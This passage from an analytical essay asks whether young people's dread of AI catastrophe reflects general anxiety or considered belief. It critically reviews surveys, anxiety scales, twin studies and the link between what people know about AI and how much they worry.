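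On Kurth's account, though, vague unease can be a sensible first reaction to uncertainty, as long as it leads to finding out more. In a month Kirsty might have read enough to resemble Nadia or Owen, or she might be worrying about something else. Owen would probably score high on the GAD-7, and perhaps Kirsty would too. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask them what they think will happen and why.

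## Whether the dread is an expression of general anxiety

Fear like Owen's or Kirsty's may be general anxiety that has settled on AI because AI is in the news. In that case, if AI dropped out of the news next year, an anxious student would find something else to fear.

AI catastrophe is also an unusually easy thing for anxious people to worry about, because nobody is likely to settle soon whether AI is safe. Some people find uncertainty distressing in itself, even when a bad outcome is unlikely, a tendency psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, suggests that this tendency and a habit of expecting the worst may reinforce fears about human survival.

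General anxiety almost certainly explains some of young people's dread of AI, since anxious people worry more about most things. A stronger claim is that anxiety explains most of the dread, so that a calm person who heard the same arguments would rarely feel it. If so, people who dread AI should be far more anxious than average, and should have been so before the dread began.

### What AI anxiety scales measure

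Psychologists have published many studies of "AI anxiety", but little of what they measure is AI dread. The standard questionnaire is Wang and Wang's Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale. It has 21 statements in four parts, and people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The examples in the table come from two studies that used the scale in China, *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* (Jin, Wu and Jin, 2026) and *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows the average answers of Tan and colleagues' 324 participants, who were twins aged 25 to 35.

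| Part of the scale | Statements | Example | Twins' average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI technology/products makes me anxious" | 3.1 |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I worry that AI technology/products will replace some people's jobs" | 4.8 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may lead to robot autonomy" | 4.9 |
| AI configuration (fear of humanlike machines) | 3 | "I find humanoid AI technology/products terrifying" | 3.7 |

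Only the four statements on sociotechnical blindness come close to describing a catastrophe. They cover misuse, malfunction, unforeseen problems and machines that act autonomously, and none of them mentions death or extinction. Someone could agree strongly with all four while thinking only of deepfakes and faulty self-driving cars.

The total score is even worse as a measure of dread. Suppose a student is terrified of AI takeover but finds AI easy to use and isn't worried about jobs. She gives 7 to the seven statements on sociotechnical blindness and humanlike machines and 1 to the other fourteen, for a total of 63. A classmate who fears only falling behind and losing his job gives the opposite answers and gets 105. The midpoint of the scale is 84, so a researcher who looked only at totals would conclude that only he has AI anxiety.

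Researchers use the term "sociotechnical blindness" in three different ways. *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024) explains that Johnson and Verdicchio introduced it for the mistake of frightening oneself by thinking about AI programs and forgetting the humans who design and run them. Wang and Wang's scale uses it as a label for fear of misuse and loss of control, so anyone who fears that AI may act autonomously gets a high score for "blindness", whether or not they have forgotten those humans. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, use it for the sense that society neglects AI's risks. Comparing results on "sociotechnical blindness" across papers may therefore mean comparing fear of AI with a complaint that society neglects its risks.

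Some researchers do ask about takeover. Uğur and Dursun, of Sakarya University in Türkiye, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. They included three statements about what they call cybernetic revolt, such as "AI may one day act against human control". The average answer was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly neutral, compared with 3.70 for general unease about AI. Jo also describes a classification by Li and Huang in which existential risk is one of eight kinds of AI anxiety. But a researcher who combines all the answers into one score can no longer tell how much of the anxiety is about these risks.

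### Existential anxiety in Saudi Arabia

Judging by its title, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study. They recruited 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media in the second half of 2023, and reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that almost everyone there dreads AI.

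The questionnaire used by Alkhalifah and colleagues consists of 13 statements from a general test of existential anxiety, which is distress about matters such as death, guilt and whether life has meaning. None of the original statements mentions AI. One is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". The researchers' only change was to add "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. A person who has feared death since childhood would truthfully agree with the statement about death, but she could not indicate that her fear has nothing to do with AI.

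Other features of the survey raise the totals. People could answer only yes or no, so a slight worry counted as much as a severe one. Each concern had two or three statements, and the researchers seem to have counted anyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of them. That would explain how 79% of people were counted as anxious about emptiness when neither of its two statements drew an anxious answer from more than 57%.

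Several statements were worded in the opposite direction, which normally guards against respondents agreeing with everything, but the added words made them very hard to interpret. For example, 82% answered no to "I know life has meaning". It's hard to believe that so many doubted this. Many probably meant that the development of AI wasn't how they knew it.

When asked about recent AI such as ChatGPT, 143 of the 300 participants said they weren't aware of it. Only 12 of the 300 had no fear of death. So at least 131 people who weren't aware of recent AI must have reported a fear of death "in terms of" it.

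The survey can't test the general-anxiety explanation either, because Alkhalifah and colleagues excluded anyone with a mental-health diagnosis. They wanted to keep existing anxiety from confusing the results, but this removed many of the people who should feel the most dread if the explanation is right. Among those who remained, the 73 participants under 20 had the lowest average, 7.6 anxious answers out of 13, while people aged 51 to 60 averaged 10.4. A better design would give a random half of the participants the original questionnaire, without the words about AI. The difference between the halves would show how much AI added.

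Ermut measured the two kinds of anxiety separately. In this survey, 323 adults in Türkiye, with an average age of 40, filled in a 16-statement version of Wang and Wang's scale and a questionnaire about death, meaninglessness and similar concerns. The two scores had a correlation of 0.23, so people with more existential concern were slightly more anxious about AI. This result is much more believable than 96%, but it comes from middle-aged adults and a scale that mostly covers learning and jobs.

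### Personality and fear of AI

Most researchers who have studied temperament have measured neuroticism, which is close to trait anxiety. Neuroticism is probably linked to fear of AI, but the link is weak.

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans aged 18 to 65 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. One randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Participants who were more neurotic or lonelier had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were more agreeable, had better social lives or had more experience with technology had more favourable views.

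This fits the weak form of the explanation. But a less favourable view of AI can be anything from mild distaste to dread, and loneliness isn't anxiety. The pattern could equally mean that people whose lives are going badly expect bad things in general. In addition, most participants were between 25 and 44, and they answered more than three years ago.

Psychologists in Germany and China have used a short questionnaire with three statements on fear of AI, one of which is that AI will destroy humankind. In surveys of 367 Germans and 879 Chinese people, most of them undergraduates, more neurotic people feared AI slightly more. The correlation was similar in the two countries but not very robust in either. In the German sample it lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the Chinese sample it narrowly lost significance after the analysis controlled for age, gender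 and other traits. The only trait that remained significant there was agreeableness, with less agreeable people more afraid.

The same three statements were also given to 351 English-speaking adults who had taken an online personality test. Surprisingly, the emotional trait that best predicted their fear of AI was a tendency to sadness and loneliness, ahead of fearfulness. It accounted for 3.7% of the variation in that fear, a correlation of about 0.19, and was most strongly linked to the statement about destroying humankind. This is one of the few results about catastrophe itself, and it points to low mood at least as much as to anxiety.

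In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) expected neurotic people to view AI more negatively. But the traits they single out from their survey of 298 American adults are agreeableness, which went with more positive attitudes, and a readiness to believe conspiracy theories, which went with more negative ones. Distrust may explain the second result better than anxiety does. Someone who thinks that powerful people routinely lie about their plans has a reason to expect the worst of AI companies, even if they aren't anxious.

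Temperament is partly inherited, so if fear of AI comes from an anxious temperament, identical twins should be more alike in that fear than fraternal twins. Tan and colleagues compared 98 identical and 64 fraternal pairs. On sociotechnical blindness, the part of the scale most closely related to loss of control, the correlation between twins was 0.43 for identical pairs and 0.09 for fraternal pairs. They estimate that genes explain 28% of the differences between people on this part, though with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 46%. On the other three parts, identical twins weren't reliably more alike than fraternal twins.

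So there may be an inherited disposition to fear losing control of AI, but it needn't be anxiety. Scores for this fear, labelled "sociotechnical blindness", had a correlation of 0.23 with respect for authority and tradition, but only 0.03 with personal unease around robots ("Robots scare me"). An anxious temperament should have raised both fears. The 0.03 may be unreliable, though, because sociotechnical blindness was also almost unrelated (0.04) to worries about what robots will do to society, and those two should overlap whatever their cause.

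Uğur and Dursun report far bigger effects. Their predictors accounted for 51% of the differences in general AI anxiety, and they conclude that psychological dispositions matter more than demographics. However, those predictors were other attitudes to technology, and they didn't measure people's general anxiety. The strongest predictors were the sense that society neglects AI's risks (a standardised coefficient of 0.36, where 0 would mean no link) and suspicion that AI is secretly monitoring people (0.35), while confidence with technology went with less AI anxiety (−0.27). In effect, they found that people who are uneasy about several aspects of AI tend to be uneasy about AI overall.

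The coefficients also deserve little weight because the published statistics are inconsistent. The F statistic measures how far a model's fit exceeds chance. It should be about 120 for a model that explains 51% of the variance with ten predictors and 1,151 people, but Uğur and Dursun report 46. Willingness to learn about AI is also associated with lower anxiety in their regression but with much higher anxiety in their simple correlations (0.61).

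Two of their simpler results are more useful. Their participants included 296 people aged 18 to 24, and they found no reliable differences between age groups on any of the nine parts of their questionnaire, including fear of revolt. Fear of revolt also correlated with fear of job loss (0.42). Anxious people may report both fears, but someone who believes that AI will soon be very powerful also has a reason to expect both. To show that general anxiety contributes to the fear of revolt, researchers would have to find that people who have this fear also worry more than most about things like their health.

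### Which way the arrows point

Jin and colleagues examined whether low mood leads to AI anxiety or follows from it. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,610 Chinese university students, whose average age was nearly 22, using Wang and Wang's scale and the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question test of depressive symptoms over the past two weeks, similar in form to the GAD-7. Depression and anxiety often occur together but are distinct, so this is indirect evidence about general anxiety.

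The researchers first drew a network in which each point is a symptom or a statement about AI. A line between two points shows how strongly the two are associated after controlling for all the others. The strongest lines joined nearly identical statements, such as two about humanlike AI being scary (0.453). Links between symptoms and AI statements were much weaker. Fatigue had the most, but its links with all 21 AI statements added up to only 0.263. The AI statement with the most links to depression was about falling behind in AI, which is a plausible worry for tired students but different from fear of extinction.

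Jin and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows instead of lines. A computer program adds, removes and reverses arrows until the diagram fits the data as well as it can. They ran it on 10,000 random resamples of their students, kept each link that appeared in at least 85% of the resulting diagrams, and pointed its arrow in the more common direction. The link between fatigue and anxiety about falling behind in AI appeared in 90% of the diagrams, but its arrow pointed from fatigue to the anxiety in only 55% of cases. Another arrow pointed from trouble concentrating to fear of humanlike AI in 63% of cases. The links look stable, but the results barely favor one direction over the other for the first.

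A one-time survey usually can't show whether anxiety causes worry about AI or worry about AI causes anxiety. If the survey measures only those two things, they will go together just as closely in either case, or if something else, such as loneliness or too many hours online, causes both.

With three or more measurements, a program can sometimes infer which causes which. Suppose that poor sleep and worry about AI both make students tired but are unrelated to each other. Among tired students, the good sleepers will then tend to be the ones who worry about AI, since something must be making them tired. A program that found this pattern could infer that poor sleep and worry both cause fatigue. But if poor sleep caused fatigue and fatigue caused worry about AI, the program couldn't distinguish this from the reverse, in which worry causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor sleep, because the data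 would look the same.

Even where a program can choose an arrow's direction, it relies on strong assumptions. Every important common cause must be measured, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include personality or how people manage their emotions. The diagram also can't contain loops, though a loop is one of the likelier possibilities here. Worry about AI could keep a student awake, and tiredness could make the worry harder to control. Jin and colleagues give arguments for both directions and say that their arrows don't establish which came first or which is the cause.

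### How much a correlation of 0.25 explains

Where these studies allow a correlation between temperament or existential concern and fear of AI to be stated, it is about 0.2. Suppose a good study of young people found slightly more, a correlation of 0.25 between trait anxiety and AI dread. The square of 0.25 is 0.0625, so differences in anxiety would account for about 6% of the variance in dread. ("Account for" is a statistical term here, and doesn't mean "cause".)

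Six per cent sounds like almost nothing, and it is easier to judge as a number of people. Take 100 young people and split them at the median on each measure, so that 50 are more worried about AI than the rest and 50 are more anxious in general. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the proportion of the more worried half who are also in the more anxious half is

1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π ≈ 0.58.

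So about 29 of the 50 more worried people would be above the median in anxiety and 21 below it. With no correlation, the split would be 25 and 25. Someone who assumed that a worried classmate was more anxious than most would be right 58% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing.

The same correlation is more noticeable at the extremes. Of the most anxious tenth of young people, about 19% would also be in the tenth most worried about AI, compared with the 10% expected by chance. A therapist who works mainly with very anxious people would therefore see extreme worry about AI nearly twice as often as it occurs among young people in general, and could easily conclude that the two are closely linked. She would seldom meet the 81% of the most worried tenth who aren't among the most anxious tenth.

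The correlation between anxiety and dread would have to be about 0.71 for anxiety to account for even half the variance in dread. At that correlation, 75% of the half with more dread of AI would be above the median in anxiety. The strong form of the explanation is right only if the correlation is roughly that large, and none of the studies of temperament found one close to it.

The true correlation may be stronger than the one found in surveys, because short questionnaires are noisy and noise weakens correlations. The usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If a few questions about AI have a reliability of 0.6 and an anxiety test has 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36, which means the two measures share 13% of their variance. But some people give high ratings to anything unpleasant, and that habit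 makes unrelated worries look connected. Correcting for either problem would still leave the shared variance well below half.

In September, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were concerned about AI and human survival. Only half of adults can be above the median in anxiety, so at least 23% of adults, nearly a third of those concerned, were concerned but not above the median. Although these answers express concern rather than dread, they rule out the idea that only unusually anxious people give worried answers to pollsters.

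### Whether anxious people notice threats sooner

People who think AI is dangerous can accept that anxious people fear it more, and argue that they might have noticed the danger first. In laboratory tasks, anxious people's attention tends to go to threatening words and faces more readily than calm people's does. If the same alertness explains their fear of AI, the question is why calm people are less afraid.

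Anxious people may be better judges of danger, or they may just be quicker to sound the alarm. Someone who worries about every new disease will worry early about the one that becomes a pandemic, but will be wrong about all the others. To find out which is true of anxious people, researchers could show students one good argument for AI catastrophe and one bad one, such as an argument based on a misquoted expert. If anxious students found both arguments more convincing than calm students did, they would have a lower threshold for alarm. If they were better at telling the good argument from the bad one, they would have better judgement. Showing that anxious students have poor judgement, or that their dread comes from anxiety, wouldn't show that AI is safe.

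If anxious people were merely early to fear AI, calm people should come to fear it too as evidence of danger spreads, and the correlation between anxiety and fear of AI should shrink. All the studies above collected their data before 2026, so they predate this year's warnings about rogue agents. Repeating one of them now would be a fair test.

### Whether worry about AI causes anxiety

A young person who comes to believe she may not live to thirty could become anxious as a result. Jo takes a similar position, describing AI anxiety as a response to stress that can worsen existing problems, not as a disorder in itself. Jo also considers the evidence on causes limited. The figures in the review come from a survey of 217 Romanian adults, in which stress from AI-related technology accounted for about 12% of the variance in anxiety. That is about twice as much as in the example above, but the figure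 concerns the strain of dealing with the technology rather than fear of catastrophe.

Whether a link between AI dread and anxiety shows which came first depends on how anxiety is measured. Neuroticism is fairly stable in adults, and few people had strong feelings about AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so fear of AI can't have caused much of an adult's neuroticism. A link between dread and neuroticism is therefore some evidence that temperament came first. The GAD-7 covers only the past two weeks, and a score can easily rise after a week of reading about rogue AI agents, so a link between dread and GAD-7 scores would fit either direction. If dread were much more closely related to GAD-7 scores than to neuroticism, that would suggest dread is making people anxious.

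None of the researchers discussed here both gave people the GAD-7 and asked them about extinction. Guingrich and Graziano came fairly close, with a personality test and a question about AI taking over the world. A more direct study would measure neuroticism, recent anxiety, distress about AI catastrophe and several unrelated worries in the same teenagers, then repeat the measurements some months later. Researchers could then see whether anxious teenagers with no particular fear of AI later developed one, or whether calm teenagers who dreaded AI became more anxious. They would need to leave out the GAD-7 question about something awful happening, because dread of AI could itself raise the score on that question.

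Whether the anxiety or the fear of AI came first is easier to establish for a single person, because somebody can ask. Owen's therapist could find out what he worried about before he heard of AI risk, and whether he stopped sleeping before or after he started reading about it. If he slept well until he started reading, his fear isn't an expression of general anxiety, however anxious he is now. If he spent the previous year convinced that he had a heart condition, general anxiety probably explains much of his distress.

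## Whether those who know the arguments worry more

A young person's history can show whether she was anxious before she feared AI, but not whether she has good reasons for the fear. If her dread is a considered belief, it should be related to what she knows about the danger. Several research groups have compared what people know about AI with how much they worry about it.

Americans who say they know a great deal about AI are more likely than others to be concerned that it will end humanity, while students who rate themselves as skilled with AI are less anxious about it. These findings are mostly compatible, because the two groups differ in what they know and what they worry about.

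### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers use "knowledge of AI" to mean at least four things. The simplest is using AI, which millions of teenagers do every day without learning much about how it works. The second is AI literacy, which means knowing how to use AI tools well and roughly how they work, including where they go wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their own competence, and occasionally with a test. The third is self-rated familiarity, or how much people say they have heard or read about AI in general or about the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. The fourth is being able to explain the arguments for and against expecting a catastrophe.

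People can have any of these without the others. A philosophy student who avoids chatbots might be able to explain well why an AI system could resist being switched off, while most of the machine learning experts in Field's survey couldn't define the technical term for that idea.

The four explanations of AI dread make different predictions about each kind of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Considered belief | General anxiety | General pessimism | Emotional contagion |
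|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Little link with dread | Anxious people may avoid AI | Little link | Little link |
| AI literacy | Weak link, in either direction | Anxious people rate their skills lower | Little link | Little link |
| Familiarity with the arguments | Dread changes as people hear more | Little link, unless anxious people read more | Little link | People with dread have heard a lot |
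| Stating both sides | People with dread do well | People with dread do no better than others | People with dread do no better than others | People with dread do badly |

If dread is a considered belief, frightened people should know the arguments, but people who know the arguments need not be frightened, since they may have studied the case for catastrophe carefully and rejected it. Learning the arguments could raise or lower worry overall, depending on how convincing they are, so a finding in either direction is compatible with considered belief. A frightened student who relies on trusted testimony may state the case badly and still have grounds for her fear.

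Self-reported familiarity with AI risk is a poor way to tell considered belief from fear picked up from others, because a student who spends hours a week among frightened friends will truthfully say she has heard a lot about it. Asking her to explain the risk would be much more informative.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares come closest to showing what happens when people hear the arguments. At their event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for about 13. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The average rose by only 6 points. Because the median can only move from one midpoint to another, a few people near the middle can shift it by 20 points.

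The average estimate rose less among people who had already heard more about the arguments: 12 points for those who had heard a little, 10 for those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 for those who had heard a great deal. Among the ten self-described experts it fell by 4 points, entirely because two of them lowered their answers. Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend weak.

Before the talk, people who had heard little about the arguments put the chance of catastrophe roughly as high as people who had heard a great deal, with no significant correlation between familiarity and estimates. This matters more for the question of considered belief than the shift does, because detailed knowledge of the arguments can't have been the reason for the newcomers' high estimates. They might have trusted someone who knew more, or they might have been pessimistic by temperament.

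It is uncertain whether familiarity and worry are really unrelated. A study of 89 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. Differences in who chose to attend the talk could also hide a link. People who already know the subject may go out of professional interest, whether or not they are worried. People who know nothing about it have less reason to go unless they are already worried. The newcomers in the audience would then be more worried than newcomers elsewhere, and familiarity would seem to make no difference even if it does among people in general.

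After the talk, a correlation appeared (−0.25), with less familiar people now giving higher estimates. Someone who surveyed the audience only afterward might have concluded that knowing the arguments makes people less worried, even though hearing them had just made people more worried.

People's confidence in their answers also rose, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But informed estimates of the risk range from about 0.1% to at least 50%, and a newcomer who learned this might well become less confident. Persuasion by a confident speaker over one evening would explain the rise at least as well as better understanding would.

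The audience was also far from typical. The event took its subject from Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title must have attracted some people and put off others. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Hundreds of researchers signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

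Among the 89, retirees outnumbered undergraduates by more than three to one, so the study offers almost no direct evidence about the young. Both authors were on stage, and one of them made the case. The polling was anonymous, but people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may still feel some pressure to agree with him. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results because they skipped one or both surveys.

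The questions assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, which makes people's answers higher than their unconditional estimates would be. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% if governments don't intervene and at almost nothing if they do, and thinks it 40% likely that they won't. Her overall estimate is about 28%, but she would tick the 60–80% range.

The other problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone the talk convinced may decide she hadn't really known the arguments, and rate her familiarity lower than she would have beforehand. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. Asking at the start would have avoided this.

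### Students, experts and the public

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies of young people to ask about extinction. The researchers invited every undergraduate at the college to take part in April 2024, and kept the 273 respondents who passed a reading check. The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement about extinction than the 175 who hadn't, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005). If the test grouped students only by whether they agreed, this result implies a gap of about 17 percentage points, for example 51% against 34%.

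The students who had taken a class also expected AI to overtake humans sooner. That may explain the connection, since anyone who expects very capable AI within a few decades has more reason to think about its dangers. The class itself may not have covered catastrophe, since a computer science class on AI may be mostly linear algebra. Students can also agree that something should be a global priority without dreading it.

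Hirabayashi and colleagues also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words. They counted 134 mentions of concerns in the replies, of which 44 were about job loss and 9, or 7%, were about extinction. The share was the same among the gloomier teenagers in Pew's survey. One of the nine wrote about human-level systems doing AI research and producing far more capable systems that take over the world, either because a person directs them to or through their own "volition". This student described a mechanism and separated misuse from loss of control, so at least one undergraduate could state a version of the case. But the researchers picked the answer as an example, and two of the four researchers belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a campus group whose members were probably more eager than most students to fill in the survey.

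Among experts, Field found that the people least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Another of the concepts was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. (That 15% is only three or four people.)

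Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. A simpler explanation is that about 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, and nearly everyone who chooses that job both knows the vocabulary and is concerned. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If the safety researchers also rated their familiarity two points higher than the others did, on a scale where ratings typically vary by about 1.3 points, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and agreement that the risks are overstated, even if the two were unrelated among everyone else.

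The most concerned experts were, however, slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. So even within one survey, whether knowledgeable people worry more depends on the kind of knowledge in question.

The best figures for the general public come from a YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults in late November and early December 2024. Overall, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This group made up 12% of the sample, or about 130 people, so its figure could be off by eight or nine points. The figure for everyone else works out at about 34%, and a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

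The 2024 paper *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes a similar result from another study, in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. The paper notes that this contradicts the "knowledge deficit" model, the idea that people fear a technology because they don't understand it.

But most of the people who were concerned about extinction in the 2024 poll didn't claim to know "a great deal" about AI. Only 12% of adults did, and 49% of them were concerned. That is about 6% of all adults, or a sixth of the 36% who were concerned. Even if learning about AI makes people worry more, it can't be the main source of the public's concern. Many of the other five-sixths may be relying on testimony, as they would for most risks, but the poll had no question about whom they had listened to.

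Respondents also judged for themselves whether they knew "a great deal", and YouGov asked about AI rather than about arguments for catastrophe. Those who chose this answer probably include some programmers, some people who watch a lot of videos about AI, and some people who tend to overrate their knowledge, who may differ from others in ways that affect their worries.

### Why AI literacy goes with less anxiety

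Studies of students mostly find that those who know more about AI, or use it more, feel better about it. In the survey behind Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 42% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said AI made them anxious, including 60% of those who never use it and 28% of daily users. The gap for anger was wider, at 59% against 18%. Some of this must be because people who are angry about AI don't want to use it.

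Students who rate their own AI skills higher also tend to be somewhat less anxious about AI. Güler, Demirdel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety*, surveyed 438 physiotherapy students in Türkiye with an average age of 20.5 and found a correlation of −0.25 between AI literacy and AI anxiety. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, a study of 1,482 people, the correlation was −0.43. The link was weaker among the 335 trainee teachers in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, where literacy and previous AI training together accounted for only about 4% of the differences in anxiety.

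These results are compatible with YouGov's because the students' anxiety was mostly about other things. Güler and colleagues used a Turkish version of Wang and Wang's scale, which has 16 statements rated from 1 to 5. Five are about learning to use AI, and only four are about misuse and loss of control. Suppose a good course on AI stops a student being nervous about learning to use it, and she lowers her ratings on those five statements by a point each. The course also persuades her that powerful systems could be hard to control, so she raises her ratings on the four about misuse and loss of control by half a point each. Her total falls by 3 points, and her average by about 0.2. A researcher would record that learning about AI had made her less anxious, although she had become more afraid of people losing control of it.

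Confidence also inflates the correlation, because a student who feels capable in general will rate her AI skills highly and her anxiety low, regardless of what she knows. The physiotherapy students rated their AI literacy at 5.3 out of 7 on average, though only about one in ten had any formal training in AI. Güler and colleagues therefore treat the score as perceived competence rather than tested knowledge.

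The nursing study allows a rough estimate of how much this matters, because it also measured self-efficacy with AI, meaning how capable people feel of handling it. Self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.51 with literacy and −0.43 with anxiety. Among students with equal self-efficacy, the correlation between literacy and anxiety would be

(−0.434 + 0.509 × 0.425) / √((1 − 0.509²)(1 − 0.425²)) ≈ −0.28.

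The variance shared by knowledge and calm falls from 19% to 8%, so more than half of the apparent link between them overlaps with how capable the students felt.

Tests of knowledge avoid this problem. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel gave 1,000 adults 17 questions about AI and asked how much they feared it. One of the four statements about fear was that AI will turn against humans, and the others were about losing our humanity, becoming obsolete and losing the ability to connect with each other. People who answered more questions correctly were slightly less afraid. Each extra correct answer went with a drop in fear of 0.09 on a seven-point scale, a correlation of about −0.11.

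In a newer study, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026), Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues asked specifically about danger to humanity, though from ChatGPT rather than from future systems. They measured knowledge with four factual questions about AI. In a German sample of 112 people, those who knew more saw less danger (a standardised coefficient of −0.27). In two Serbian samples, one of 472 people with an average age of 25, there was no direct link. Among the Serbian women, knowing more seemed to go with seeing less danger for those who were less authoritarian and more danger for those who were more authoritarian. The researchers call their models exploratory and removed non-significant links before settling on them, so the individual results may not replicate.

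People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge therefore seem to fear AI slightly less, or about the same. This may be because learning how AI works removes some bad reasons for fear without supplying better ones. Someone who pictures a conscious robot with a grudge will probably worry less after learning how a language model predicts text. But a course that explained this might never mention the argument about goals and power, which doesn't require an AI to be conscious or hold a grudge.

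Tully and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy thought AI more capable and were less likely to see it as magical. The argument for catastrophe starts from the claim that AI will become very capable, so AI literacy may make that claim easier to accept even as it reduces fear overall. Low scorers were more willing to use AI despite being more afraid of it, so a teenager who uses chatbots heavily may still be worried about AI.

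If this is right, fear could fall as people learn the basics and rise again among those who go on to learn the arguments about catastrophe. Field asked about both kinds of knowledge, but surveyed only experts and had them rate themselves, so this pattern is a guess for everyone else.

### Worried people may look for the arguments

People choose what to learn, which weakens most of the evidence that informed people worry more. A student who is already frightened may read a lot about AI risk and then tell a pollster that she knows a great deal. Students who think AI will transform the world are more likely to sign up for a class on it. The safety researchers in Field's study presumably chose that work because they were already concerned.

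*Dynamic pathways in the development of university students' AI literacy* proposes that anxious students pay more attention to what AI can do and what might go wrong, and become more AI-literate as a result. Anxiety can also reduce literacy, since some people avoid subjects that frighten them. The negative correlations among physiotherapy and nursing students suggest that avoidance, or a lack of confidence, is the stronger influence on ordinary AI skills. Anxiety could easily have a different effect on how much people read about extinction.

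People who find the argument convincing may also be more likely to keep reading about it. Suppose 1,000 students hear a short version of the argument for catastrophe, and 200 find it convincing. Half of those 200 go on to read more, as do 5% of the other 800. Of the 140 students who read more, 100, or 71%, believe the argument, compared with 12% of the remaining 860. A survey would find a strong link between knowledge and worry even though the extra reading hadn't changed anyone's mind. These numbers are invented, but something similar must happen with any subject that people study in their free time, whether or not its claims are true.

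This weakens the inference from "informed people worry more" to "the arguments are good", but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad. It also doesn't make a well-read student's belief unreasonable, as long as she read the best replies too and they could have changed her mind.

Kestin and Soares partly avoid the problem because they questioned the same people twice. Self-selection can explain why their audience's estimates started at 50%, but not why they rose during the evening. The study had no comparison group, though, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice. If half the audience had heard a talk on another subject before answering again, comparing the two halves would have separated these effects.

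Field did randomly assign each expert one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about AI or other powerful technologies, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance, and a vivid account of the near future raised it no more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large effect. Experts may also have settled opinions that a short passage is unlikely to change. Other researchers have randomly assigned news texts about AI to members of the public, but a news text seldom sets out the whole argument.

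### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to test whether young people can state the arguments for and against AI catastrophe. Field asked adults with machine learning experience to rate their own familiarity with technical terms. Tully and colleagues tested what adults knew about AI itself. The Harvard students were the right age, but a free-text question about their biggest concern can't show how they would have explained extinction risk if asked. More than half of them wished the university had more classes on AI's future impact, so many presumably felt they had more to learn.

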